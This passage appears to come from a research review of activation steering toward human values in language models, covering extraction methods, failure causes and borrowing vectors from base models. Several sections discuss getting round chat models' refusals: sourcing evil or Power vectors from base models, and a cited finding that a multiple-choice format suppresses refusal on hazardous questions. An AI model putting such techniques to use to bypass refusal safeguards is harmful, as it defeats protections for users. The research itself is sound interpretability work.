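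The vector for a value is unlikely to cancel so completely, but it may combine several directions. For example, a model might represent the two components of Power, status and control, as perpendicular directions of equal length. If half of the answers express each component, the average vector has a cosine of only 0.71 with either direction. With four such components, the cosine falls to 0.5. Steering would then move the model partly towards each component, which may not be enough to change an answer about any of them.

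In the datasets that Braun and colleagues found least steerable, the differences between paired answers pointed in scattered directions. They think these datasets steer poorly because they lack a common direction, but noisy examples would also scatter the differences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis on the same datasets, helps distinguish these explanations by comparing vectors from small random samples with a vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. If a vector has converged like this and still does not steer the model, more of the same data is unlikely to help.

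These sample sizes come from single answer tokens, and written answers probably need larger ones. The small samples also came from the same 500 pairs as the reference vector, which raises the cosines somewhat. Comparing vectors from two separate halves of the data is safer. Even then, agreement only rules out random error, because two halves with the same share of refusals would produce the same contaminated direction.

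To look for several directions, a researcher can divide the Power answers by component or topic and extract a vector from each group. Steering with each vector on every group of questions is more informative than only comparing the cosines between vectors, because two nearly perpendicular vectors can both steer the same behaviour. When Braun and colleagues used seven kinds of prompt to extract vectors for one behaviour, the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors steered about equally well on average. If the status vector changes answers about status but not about control, and the control vector does the reverse, a single Power vector describes the model poorly.

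Another option is to steer with several directions at once. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests such a method and reports that it reached higher concept scores on a set of emotions than any competing method did at any level of fluency. Some concepts may therefore need more than one direction, but the comparison does not prove this because the methods also differ in other ways.

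A value can also be easy to detect in a model's activations but hard to change. Han and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell answers that expressed a value from answers that did not, and the classifiers scored about 0.95 out of 1 on F1, a measure of accuracy. But steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the classifiers' directions raised value scores by only 1.72 points, compared with 2.41 for the difference in means. The direction that best separates the two kinds of answers need not be the one that most affects what the model writes.

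### A value that is already near the maximum

A good vector will appear weak if the model already expresses the value strongly, as with the traits that Zeng and colleagues call "natural". Han and colleagues give an example in which a team leader must decide whether to ask an employee with problems at home to work extra hours. Without steering, the model already recommended flexible hours and a lighter workload. With the Benevolence vector, it advised more firmly against the extra hours, but a judge had little room to award a higher score because the unsteered answer was already benevolent.

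To test this explanation, they gave several models Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is scored from 1 to 6. The correlation between a value's unsteered score and its change after steering was −0.66 for vectors from uninstructed answers and −0.74 for vectors from answers under a value instruction. They conclude that weak effects on some values reflect a high starting score rather than an ineffective vector.

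The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because the starting score enters both sides of the comparison. If b is the score before steering and s is the score after it, the correlation is between b and the effect, s − b. If s and b were unrelated and had equal variance, this correlation would be −1/√2, or about −0.71. The two reported values fall on either side of that figure, so they could arise from any process that leaves the final scores unrelated to the starting ones, including steering that makes the model answer partly at random.

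A bounded scale can produce similar figures even if all the vectors are equally effective. Suppose four values start at 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale with a maximum of 6, and each vector would add 2 points if there were no maximum. The scores become 4, 5, 6 and 6, so the gains are 2, 2, 2 and 1, and their correlation with the starting scores is −0.77. Han and colleagues propose this kind of ceiling. Their results fit it well but do not show that the vectors for high-scoring values were as effective as the others.

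Random answering is not a convincing explanation for the main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because the two kinds of vector raised its average score in English by 1.86 and 2.44 points. A ceiling probably accounts for part of the pattern. Plotting the final scores against the starting scores would help estimate how much, by showing whether the final scores bunch near 6. Correlating the gain with the average of the starting and final scores would also remove the built-in relationship, since that correlation is zero whenever the two scores have equal variance.

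Steering downwards is a more direct test. If Benevolence is near its maximum and the vector is good, subtracting the vector should lower the score even though adding it does little. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) illustrates how much an upward test can miss. It steered three models along eight personality dimensions derived from the psychologist Carl Jung, and most of the effect was downward. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap between the lowest and highest scores was about 50 points on some dimensions, but no dimension in any of the three models rose more than 10.8 points above its unsteered score.

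A lower score after subtracting a vector does not prove that the vector is good, because damaged text may also score low. Subtracting an unrelated vector of the same length is a useful control. If only the Benevolence vector lowers the Benevolence score when subtracted, and the text remains coherent, then a ceiling is a good explanation for why adding the vector has little effect. In contrast, one of the Jungian dimensions in Llama reached its highest score when the researchers subtracted its vector, which suggests a poor direction rather than a ceiling.

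A less restrictive test can also show whether the scale or the model is limiting the measured effect. A judge that compares steered and unsteered answers side by side can detect a firmer expression of Benevolence that a six-point scale would miss. Comparisons between models also need each model's unsteered score. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports unsteered emotion scores of 16.5 for Llama and 23.2 for Gemma, so a steered score of 30 would be a gain of 13.5 points for Llama and 6.8 for Gemma.

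None of this helps explain weak steering towards values that a model rarely expresses, because a value such as Power has plenty of room to rise if it starts near the bottom of the scale.

### Recovery during an answer

Steering may also work at first and then stop working. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards an unrelated one. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering was still active.

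McKenzie and colleagues steered models with individual features from sparse autoencoders, setting each strength so that the first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance. A judge model looked for explicit restarts. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, each improved in less than 1 per cent of their answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The researchers could not tell whether size, architecture or training made the largest model different.

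They also identified 26 features whose activity differed between relevant and irrelevant answers. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced the restart rate from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, whereas removing random features did not reduce successful recoveries. The features therefore contribute to the restarts, but most restarts still happened when they were set to zero.

The model can evidently restart just from reading irrelevant text, without detecting the altered activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the irrelevant opening of a steered answer, as if it had written the opening itself, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases and nearly always recovered. It is harder to explain why the model stays on the subject afterwards. With steering still active, the text after a restart scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 when the model continued from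 an equally long relevant passage and 8.7 when it had no such passage. Recent relevant text therefore explains only about half of the improvement.

Models explicitly recover from steering too rarely to make a strong vector look weak. Even if every successful restart in Llama-3.3-70B had cancelled the effect of steering on that answer, the average effect would have fallen by less than 4 per cent, and by even less in the small models that most extraction studies use. But the judge counted only restarts that the model announced, so these figures exclude any cases where a model returned to the subject without comment.

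The experiment also steered models towards irrelevant subjects rather than values. A model steered towards Power can answer a question about a colleague while staying on topic, so the steering may not prompt it to restart. But a chat model might start recommending domination, then withdraw the advice because it is harmful. McKenzie and colleagues leave steering towards harmful content as an open question.

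Not all steering effects fade. *VERS* (2026) describes adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in each of a reasoning model's answers, mostly on mathematics problems, to reduce expressions of doubt. The effect did not weaken between the start and end of the answers. This shows that a steering effect can last, but not that a Power vector's effect would, because the experiment concerned a different behaviour and altered only 3 to 5 per cent of the tokens.

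A researcher can look for recovery by scoring each part of an answer separately. If the Power score is high in the first third and close to the unsteered level in the last, the vector worked at first and the model then moved away from Power. To see whether the text itself prompted the change, the researcher can have the unsteered model continue the steered opening and compare how often the steered and unsteered models move away from Power.

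### Telling the causes apart

The causes should produce different results across three tests: comparing vectors computed from two halves of the data, subtracting the vector instead of adding it, and scoring the parts of an answer separately. The table assumes the vector is applied at a reasonable layer and strength.

| Cause | Two halves of the data | Subtracting the vector | Score during an answer |
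|---|---|---|---|
| Too few or noisy answers | Vectors disagree | Little consistent effect | Little change throughout |
| Refusal in the vector | Vectors can agree | Refusals may decrease, with little change in the value | Low if the model refuses |
| Several directions | Vectors agree once the sample is large | Effect depends on the topic | Depends on the topic |
| Ceiling | Vectors agree | Value falls | High throughout |
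| Recovery | Vectors agree | Value may fall | Rises, then returns to normal |

These causes can occur together. A Benevolence vector may contain some refusal while the model is near the ceiling, so the refusal check is still needed even if the downward test succeeds.

For Power in a cautious chat model, the easiest first check is to count the refusals in the positive set. The next is to compare two halves of the remaining answers. If the halves disagree, there are probably too few usable answers, and sampling more from the same model may only produce more of its mildest expressions of Power. In that case, the researcher needs positive examples that can be obtained even when the model refuses to write them.

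## Extracting from supplied text or unprompted answers

When a model will not write positive examples on request, a researcher can have it read text that someone else wrote, or collect its answers to ordinary questions and pick out those that happen to express the value. Neither method tells the model to adopt a value, so it has no such instruction to refuse. Supplied text can cover any value that someone is willing to write about, but the resulting vector may represent a value the model recognises rather than one it acts on. Unprompted answers avoid that doubt, but they cover only the values the model already expresses.

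### Matched pairs for Security

Haoran Jin and others developed a supplied-text method, ConVA, in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. They first asked GPT-4o for 100 sentences that promote a value and 100 that oppose it. For Security, the two sets also differed in topic. Of the 25 most frequent words in each set, 22 were rare or missing in the other. The positive sentences often mentioned online, digital and financial matters, and the negative ones hardly did, so a vector extracted from the two sets would partly separate computing and money from other topics.

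They then had GPT-4o write the positive texts first, 25 in each of four formats (first-person or third-person, statement or question). For each text, GPT-4o wrote a counterpart in which the person does the opposite for a good reason, while the situation and grammar stay as close to the original as possible. An invented pair for Security might be:

- Maria took the fixed-rate mortgage because she wanted her family to know what they would owe each month.
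- Maria turned down the fixed-rate mortgage because she wanted her family to be free to move at short notice.

Maria, her family and the mortgage appear in both sentences, so they largely cancel in the comparison, leaving her choice and her motive. Because Maria has a sensible reason in both, the pair does not also contrast good decisions with bad ones. In the real Security pairs, 17 of the 25 most frequent words were the same in both sets, including "family" and "financial". Words such as "safe" were frequent only in the positive set, and words such as "freely" only in the negative set.

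The model under study reads all 200 texts, and the value vector comes from a linear classifier trained on its activations at each layer. Jin and others steered only at layers where the classifier was more than 90 per cent accurate on new texts, and left out the last five layers because steering there made the output less fluent.

Matching does not remove every unwanted difference. In the invented pair, Maria accepts an offer in one sentence and rejects it in the other. If most pairs did this, the vector would also encode acceptance. The second sentence also expresses Self-Direction rather than just lacking Security, and the word "freely" suggests that some of the real counterparts do too. A Security vector extracted from such pairs would point partly away from Self-Direction.

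To see what the vectors represent, Jin and others listed the tokens that each one promotes most in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The Hedonism vector promoted "indulge" and "treats". The Security vector promoted "security" and "diligence", but also "Installing", which may come from computer security. The list for Power contained "politician" and several unrelated fragments.

Three people judged that Llama-2-7b-chat's answers favoured the intended value 79 to 87 per cent of the time when ConVA steered the model, and 30 to 43 per cent of the time when a prompt asked for the value. The supplied text accounts for only part of this difference, because ConVA also steers at many layers and adjusts the strength for each token. Matching the sentences did help, since vectors from the unmatched ones worked less well. The classifier may be the weaker part of the method, since Han and colleagues steered better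 with differences in means than with classifier directions.

Power was still harder to control than most other values and more sensitive to the amount of data. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using only 80 of the 100 pairs made no difference for Hedonism or Stimulation but lowered the success rate for Achievement and Power by about 13 to 40 per cent. Refusals during extraction cannot explain this, because the model wrote nothing at that stage. The model may have hedged or refused while being steered, or the texts about Power may have had less in common with one another.

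### More values and more balanced answers

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) extended context-matched pairs to 31 values in *VISPA*, including cultural dimensions, moral theories and non-Western values such as honour. The values also include toxicity and harmfulness, which a chat model would tend to refuse to demonstrate. They tried three ways of computing the vector: the average difference, a classifier like ConVA's, and the main axis along which the activations vary.

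Their system picks the values most relevant to a question, steers a separate answer towards each, and has another model merge the answers. On health questions, with Llama-2-7B merging, this raised the share of relevant values covered from 21 to 36 per cent. With Qwen2.5-7B, the system covered 37 per cent, while a competing method that only prompted for different personas covered 44 per cent. These scores are for the merged answers, so they don't measure how well any one of the 31 vectors works.

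Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, drew their pairs from answers to dilemmas. They had a language model write 1,501 situations in which two of Schwartz's 19 refined values conflict, with a short answer in favour of each value. Both answers had to be about equally defensible. For Power, for example, they paired an answer that strongly expresses the value (the positive text) with one that does not (the negative text).

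This requirement makes a Power vector less likely to encode bad advice, but it also excludes the harsher forms of Power, much as refusals do when the model writes its own examples. If the negative text is the other answer to the same dilemma, it will usually express a competing value, so the vector may combine more Power with less Benevolence.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh used vectors from supplied text to adapt the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the value rankings of 152 survey respondents. Steering with these vectors worked nearly as well as naming the most relevant values in the prompt, and doing both worked best. The average rank correlation between a respondent's values and those in the answers was 0.13 with neither, 0.34 with steering, 0.37 with the prompt, and 0.48 with both.

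The model's answers matched respondents least well when the respondents prioritized self-enhancement values such as power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that these values conflict with the model's prosocial habits. This explanation fits the low final match better than the effect of steering. Steering raised the correlation from −0.04 to 0.15 and 0.22 in the two groups that started lowest. Those gains are close to the overall average of about 0.2, so the vectors seem to have worked normally from a lower starting point.

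### Reading about a value and acting on it

The main drawback of supplied text is that it is unclear what the vector represents. When a model processes a sentence saying that Maria took the fixed-rate mortgage, its activations may encode that Maria wants security. To follow a story, a model has to represent what the characters want, including characters whose values it would never express in its own answers. A vector built from such sentences could therefore represent "someone here holds this value" and have little to do with how the model gives advice.

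In a standard language model, the residual stream at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a model writes an answer and then reads the same answer after the same prompt, the activations are therefore the same, apart from rounding. The important differences are where the text appears and whether the model would have written it. A sentence about a character in a story is furthest from the model's own behaviour. An answer in the assistant's turn is much closer, but if the model would never have given that answer, the activations may partly reflect the mismatch.

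Jin and others did not compare their vectors with vectors from the model's own answers, so their results don't show how closely the two agree. Indirect evidence suggests that they overlap. Steering with ConVA's vectors changes the advice that a model gives, so the directions affect what the model writes as well as how it reads. Chua and colleagues also found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in a model's responses matched those in its prompts.

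But if two vectors both steer a model as intended, that is weak evidence that they are the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' three "evil" vectors all steered the model as intended but pointed in quite different directions. A model could also represent its own values differently from Maria's, much as the Othello network distinguished its own pieces from its opponent's.

A direct test would use a trait that models show freely, such as exaggeration. A researcher could extract one vector from the model's own exaggerated and plain answers, then extract two more while the model reads the same answers, first as quotations in a user's message and then as reports of what a third person said. If the vectors had high cosine similarity and similar steering effects, that would support using supplied text for values like Power, although a result for an easy trait would not prove that the method works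 for a difficult one. An easier check is possible with ConVA's texts, since half are in the first person and half in the third, and a researcher could extract a vector from each half and compare them.

Refusal can still contaminate a vector extracted from supplied text if the researcher measures activations just before the model would reply, so the vector's overlap with a refusal direction is worth checking here too.

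### Multiple-choice answers

Contrastive activation addition is a special case of supplied text in which the model reads multiple-choice questions with the answer letter filled in. The two texts in a pair differ only in that letter, so they are very closely matched. But a letter expresses Power only through the option it stands for, which may be why some of the vectors that Tan and colleagues tested encoded the answer letters.

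The format also affects how much refusal appears in the activations. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B a benchmark of hazardous-knowledge questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The models almost never refused in the multiple-choice format, even on questions that Llama usually refused in the open-ended format. Llama was about as accurate on those questions as on the ones it never refused.

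They then measured the cosine between the models' activations and a refusal direction. At layer 11 of Llama, questions it usually refused had cosines of 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended format and about 0.035 in the multiple-choice format. Harmless questions had a cosine of about 0.03. In the open-ended format, the cosine rose with how often Llama refused the question. This pattern disappeared in the multiple-choice format, so the change of format did not simply lower the cosine by the same amount for every question.

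The instruction about how to answer had more effect than the list of options. There is also some evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing. Epifantsev and colleagues disabled ten of the attention heads that most promote answer letters in Llama. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens.) The probability of starting a refusal rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads had little effect. In Qwen, the same intervention did not bring refusal back, and the difference in cosines was small and based on only 67 refused questions.

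Less refusal helps extraction, since less of it can enter the vector, but it is a problem for measurement. A model that chooses the power-seeking option on a questionnaire may still decline to write a paragraph in favour of power, so multiple-choice tests could overstate steerability for the values that models most often refuse to express. Researchers should also compare overlaps with refusal only between vectors from the same format, because a low overlap in a multiple-choice Power vector may reflect the format rather than cleaner examples. All this is an extrapolation from two small models and questions about dangerous facts, and values may behave differently.

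### Sorting ordinary answers

Han and colleagues extracted vectors from 26,334 ordinary answers. These vectors come from the model's own behaviour, because it had no system prompt specifying what to value. A judge gave each answer one of five labels, from strongly opposing the value to strongly supporting it. Three people agreed with the judge 91.5 per cent of the time on a sample of 300 answers.

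The positive and negative answers are not matched, so they can differ in topic as well as in the value they express. In Han and colleagues' example for Achievement, the positive answer responds to a question about earning a higher salary, and the negative answer to a question about no longer measuring one's worth by productivity. Each answer largely goes along with its question, so the contrast includes the difference between careers and self-esteem as well as the presence or absence of Achievement. Averaging over thousands of questions reduces such topic differences only if they vary from one question to the next. If questions about careers nearly always produce answers that express Achievement, the topic will stay in the vector.

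The negative answer in this example also argues against Achievement, so the negative set contains at least some answers that oppose the value.

### What a value instruction adds

Han and colleagues also repeated the procedure with system prompts telling the model to prioritise the value, drawing one of 500 for each question. The same judge then sorted the answers. They call the vector from unprompted answers "intrinsic" and the vector from instructed answers "prompted".

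In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the intrinsic and prompted vectors for the same value had positive cosines. To find out what each vector contains beyond this overlap, the researchers subtracted its projection onto the other and steered with the remainder. The subtraction reduced the prompted vectors by 32 to 73 per cent. If those figures refer to length, the cosines were between about 0.73 and 0.96. The table shows the average change in value scores across ten values and five languages.

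| Vector added to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Written answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the prompted part | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the intrinsic part | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Subtracting from each vector its component along the other leaves the prompted vector with most of its effect on the questionnaire but removes most of the intrinsic vector's effect. The subtraction shortens both vectors by the same fraction, because that fraction depends only on the angle between them. The prompted vector therefore seems to contain something the intrinsic one lacks that raises the scores.

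In Qwen's written answers, however, the two remainders have nearly equal effects. One explanation is that the extra component makes the model more likely to choose the rating that seems to be expected on the test, without changing its advice as much. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct do not fit this explanation. At the same steering strength, the prompted remainder raised its written-answer scores by an average of 0.73 points, and the intrinsic remainder by about 0.01.

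Han and colleagues studied the extra component by subtracting the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each value. The ten differences had an average pairwise cosine of 0.476, and a single shared direction accounted for 48 to 68 per cent of their variance. They should have little in common if instructions merely made each value stronger. Han and colleagues interpret the shared direction as compliance with instructions. The cosines alone cannot confirm this, because anything shared by all the intrinsic vectors would also appear in the differences, with its sign reversed. But adding the shared direction made the model better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translation, which are unrelated to Schwartz's values. It hardly helped with strict formatting that the model seemed unable to produce, so it appears to make the model use abilities it already has rather than give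 it new ones.

The way they sorted the answers probably explains why compliance enters the vector. In the prompted condition, every answer follows an instruction to express the value. The positive set contains the answers that obeyed, and the negative set contains those that did not, including any refusals. The difference in means is then roughly

prompted vector = value + compliance

The compliance term disappears when the model has no instruction to follow. The prompted vector also points away from refusal, because any refusals are in the negative set.

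A comparison with Anthropic's persona vectors fits this account. The intrinsic Power vector had a cosine of 0.03 with the persona vector for altruism and −0.21 with the one for forgiveness, while the prompted Power vector had cosines of 0.23 and 0.09. Telling a model to value power is unlikely to make its concept of power more altruistic, so the higher cosines more likely come from a component that the prompted Power vector and the persona vectors share because both methods rely on instructions.

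Prompted vectors also represent the value more narrowly. Han and colleagues measured how widely each vector spreads probability over the model's vocabulary, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.313 for intrinsic vectors and 0.141 for prompted ones, which favour obvious words such as "success" for Achievement. Prompts that described the value without naming it raised the average only to 0.159, so naming the value was not the main cause of the narrowness. A model instructed to express a value seems to state it more explicitly than it would in ordinary advice.

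### Values that the model never expresses unprompted

If the model never expresses a value in its ordinary answers, the positive set is empty and has no average. Asking more questions helps only if the model expresses the value rarely rather than never. Finding no examples among 26,334 answers would suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model expresses the value in fewer than about one in 9,000 answers to questions of that kind. It would not show that the model lacks a representation of the value.

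The method fails for rare values even when some answers express them, because the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a model sincerely recommends domination in one answer out of 1,000, and the judge accepts all of these but also wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the other answers. From 26,334 answers, the positive set would receive about 26 correct examples and 263 mistakes. About 91 per cent of the set would be wrong, and the vector would mostly represent whatever misled the judge. A 1 per cent error rate is optimistic for a judge that disagrees with people on 8.5 per cent of answers. To use natural variation for rare values, a researcher would need to check the accepted answers by hand or with a second, stricter judge.

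A value can also appear in unprompted answers only in its mildest form. Ordinary advice about negotiating a raise or leading a team would probably give a vector for mild ambition, as filtered answers can. Questions that invite harsher answers would widen the range, but the more a question pushes the model towards an answer, the more the method resembles prompting and the more likely the model is to refuse. To extract the harsher forms of Power, a researcher needs supplied text or another model that will express them.

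## Borrowing a vector from a base model or a related model

When a chat model will not express a value, a researcher can sometimes extract the vector from a related model that will, and then use it in the chat model. The related model is usually the chat model's base model, but it can also be a fine-tuned variant of the chat model. A base model continues a text about a ruthless character much as it continues any other text, so it can produce answers that the chat model refuses to write. A borrowed vector works only if the same direction has the same effect in both models.

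### Why relatives share directions

Post-training adjusts the base model's weights without changing the size of the residual stream, and the layers probably still use many of the directions they learned in pretraining. A direction for Power in the base model therefore has a reasonable chance of working in the chat model.

Separately pretrained models start from different random weights and need not use the same coordinates. Suppose that model B represents everything exactly as model A does, except for a rotation of 90°. If A's value vector is (3, 1), B's is (−1, 3), which is perpendicular to it. Adding (3, 1) to B's residual stream would therefore not move it along B's value vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the representations of language and vision models approximately match after a rotation. Models can also differ in width. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct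 has 3,584 numbers per token and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 5,120, so a vector from one cannot be added to the other.

Researchers can get round this by fitting a map between the two models' activation spaces. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it on 12,800 neutral texts and fitted linear maps between their activations. They used the maps to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment from one model to another. A borrowed difference-in-means vector had 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect of the recipient model's own vector. Directions for detecting the concept kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance. Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text. Fitting such a map does not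 require the models to comply with a request, because they only process text. But chat models do not refuse to express positive sentiment, so these results may not hold for Power.

Maps can also transfer vectors between models of different sizes. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes steering the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions.

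A vector can be moved without a map between models of the same size that share a base, but it often keeps only part of its effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Vectors swapped between base models and their relatives gave 28 to 74 per cent of the gain from a model's own vector. Related models also seem to respond more similarly to persona prompts. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), the effects of personas in one model explained a median of 47 per cent of the variation in their effects in another. The highest figure, 70 per cent, was for two models that different developers had post-trained from the same base.

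### What survives post-training

Whether a base model's vector still works after post-training depends on what the vector represents. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with its Instruct version and a third-party version fine-tuned on example answers. The truthfulness directions were very similar in all three. They also used the base model's direction and the Instruct version's own direction to change whether the Instruct version called a statement true or false. The two effects differed by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete change.

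Refusal was different. The Instruct version refused all 100 harmless test prompts when its own refusal direction was added. It refused 98 with the direction from the separately fine-tuned version, but only 8 with the direction from the base model. The two post-trained models had evidently learned similar refusal directions from their common starting point, but the base model's direction could not replace the Instruct version's own.

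A value vector could behave like either. Pretraining text describes many ambitious and domineering people, so a base model has probably learned a good deal about Power. But developers train chat models not to recommend domination, and that training may change the Power direction or how later layers respond to it.

### Four traits during pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this for character traits. They extracted persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published checkpoints from the whole run. The 17 range from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens, and most are from early in the run, when the researchers expected the vectors to form.

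Developers do not train base models to follow system prompts, so the researchers used third-person descriptions of a character called Alex. For evil, the positive description says Alex intends to cause harm, and the negative one says he follows a strong ethical compass. The researchers rewrote each question as the start of a situation, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet", and had the model continue the text, which gives it no role to decline. For Power, a researcher could describe an Alex who wants control over everyone he works with, then have the model continue a sentence about a colleague who asks for a share of the credit.

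Base models can still refuse. Du and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B opened with a refusal on 21 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 98 per cent for the Instruct version. Counting refusals in a donor's answers is therefore worthwhile too.

The length of the residual stream varies greatly between checkpoints, which makes a fixed steering strength misleading. If the stream has a typical length of 20 at one checkpoint and 80 at another, adding a vector of length 10 is a push of one half in the first and one eighth in the second. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore scaled each vector to the model they were steering:

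h → h + cμ(v/‖v‖)

Here v/‖v‖ is the vector scaled to length 1, μ is the average length of the residual stream at the chosen layer of the steered model, and c is the length of the push as a fraction of μ. With c = 0.5, the pushes in the example have lengths 10 and 40.

The first vectors that steered the model appeared after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They may form earlier, because the method can extract a vector only once the model writes coherent text that expresses the trait. The evil vector reached its full effect almost immediately, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to how common and how simple each trait is in the training text.

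Vectors from these early checkpoints still steered the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct in its ordinary chat format, though vectors from later checkpoints had larger effects. The early vectors worked even though, at the earliest usable checkpoint, a vector had a cosine of only about 0.3 (an angle of 73°) with the one from the end of pretraining. The strength of the steering may partly explain this. The researchers used a c of 0.55 for evil in the Instruct model, so a vector with a cosine of 0.3 still moves the stream along the final direction by about a sixth of the stream's typical length.

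To check that the vectors did more than disturb the model, the researchers steered with random directions and with vectors computed after randomly switching the positive and negative labels. They used three random seeds at each of five checkpoints, with the same layer and strength as for the real vectors. The control vectors had effects near zero, while the real vectors' effects were three to ten times as large. For sycophancy, the controls mostly lowered the score. These are good controls for the vectors within each checkpoint, but they don't test transfer because the researchers ran them on the base checkpoints and not on the Instruct model.

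### Suppression during preference training

OLMo-3's developers post-trained it in three stages and published a model from each. They first fine-tuned it on example answers. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered all three models with the same vectors from the base model.

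Fine-tuning on examples reduced the effect of the impoliteness vector, which makes sense because the examples are polite, but increased the effect of the evil vector. DPO then reduced the effects of both the evil and sycophancy vectors, and reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly further. The researchers conclude that pretraining creates these directions and that post-training, mainly DPO, reduces their expression.

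They suggest that the rise after fine-tuning occurs because vectors are easier to extract from models that follow instructions. This could explain the results for vectors extracted from the fine-tuned model itself, but not the transfer tests, which used only base-model vectors. The fine-tuned model may give more direct advice than a base model, so that steering towards evil shows up more clearly in its answers.

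A smaller effect after DPO may also mean that the direction has moved away from the base vector, that the later layers respond less to the same direction, or that the model refuses more often when steered towards evil. Extracting a new vector after DPO and comparing its effect with the old one's would help separate these explanations. If the new vector steers much better, the direction has moved. If both steer poorly, one of the other explanations is more likely.

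This makes the model from just before DPO a promising source for a Power vector, if the developers have published it. Unlike the base model, it accepts chat prompts, but it has not yet gone through the stage that most reduced evil and sycophancy. It may still refuse. Du and colleagues tested a Llama model fine-tuned only on example answers, and it refused 99 per cent of harmful prompts. So a model can learn to refuse at a different stage from the one that weakens a persona vector.

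### Descriptions, dialogues and stories

The donor's vector also depends on the kind of text the donor continues. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted "evil" from OLMo-3-7B using dialogues and stories as well as descriptions of Alex. The table shows how much each vector raised the average evil score, out of 100, on each kind of text. Without steering, the scores were below 2.

| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
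|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

The vector from the same kind of text was the strongest of the three only on descriptions. Dialogues were the easiest to steer whichever of the three vectors was used, and the dialogue vector was the weakest on stories, where its effect was not statistically significant. Pooling all the answers into one vector gave an average rise of 12.4, slightly below the 12.8 for descriptions alone. Descriptions also had by far the highest pass rate, but their vector damaged the text most. Text steered with it had an average coherence of 56, compared with 71 or 72 for the other two.

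As described earlier, the vectors brought out different facets of evil. A researcher who borrows a Power vector would therefore have to decide which form of Power it should capture. Stories might depict Power through tyrants and dialogues through office rivals, and a vector from either could miss what matters in a chat model's advice.

### The replication on Apertus

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data and a different tokenizer. All four traits were already present in some form at its earliest published checkpoint, 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining, so the study could not show when the vectors first appear. Vectors from later checkpoints again steered the Instruct version more strongly.

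Apertus's Instruct version suppressed the traits less overall than OLMo's, although it too had gone through preference training. The amount of suppression therefore seems to depend on the data and the recipe, as well as on whether developers use preference training. Evil was an exception, since evil vectors from before about 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the Instruct version. The researchers used a c of 0.3 for evil, compared with 0.5 for sycophancy and 0.7 for impoliteness, so weaker steering may account for some of the difference. Even so, the result limits the claim that early vectors survive post-training for the trait that chat models are most likely to refuse.

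The facets did not fully replicate either. Steering with the dialogue vector produced very little sadism in OLMo but noticeably more in Apertus. The same kind of prompt can apparently recover different facets of a trait from different donor models.

### "Evil" in gpt-oss-20b

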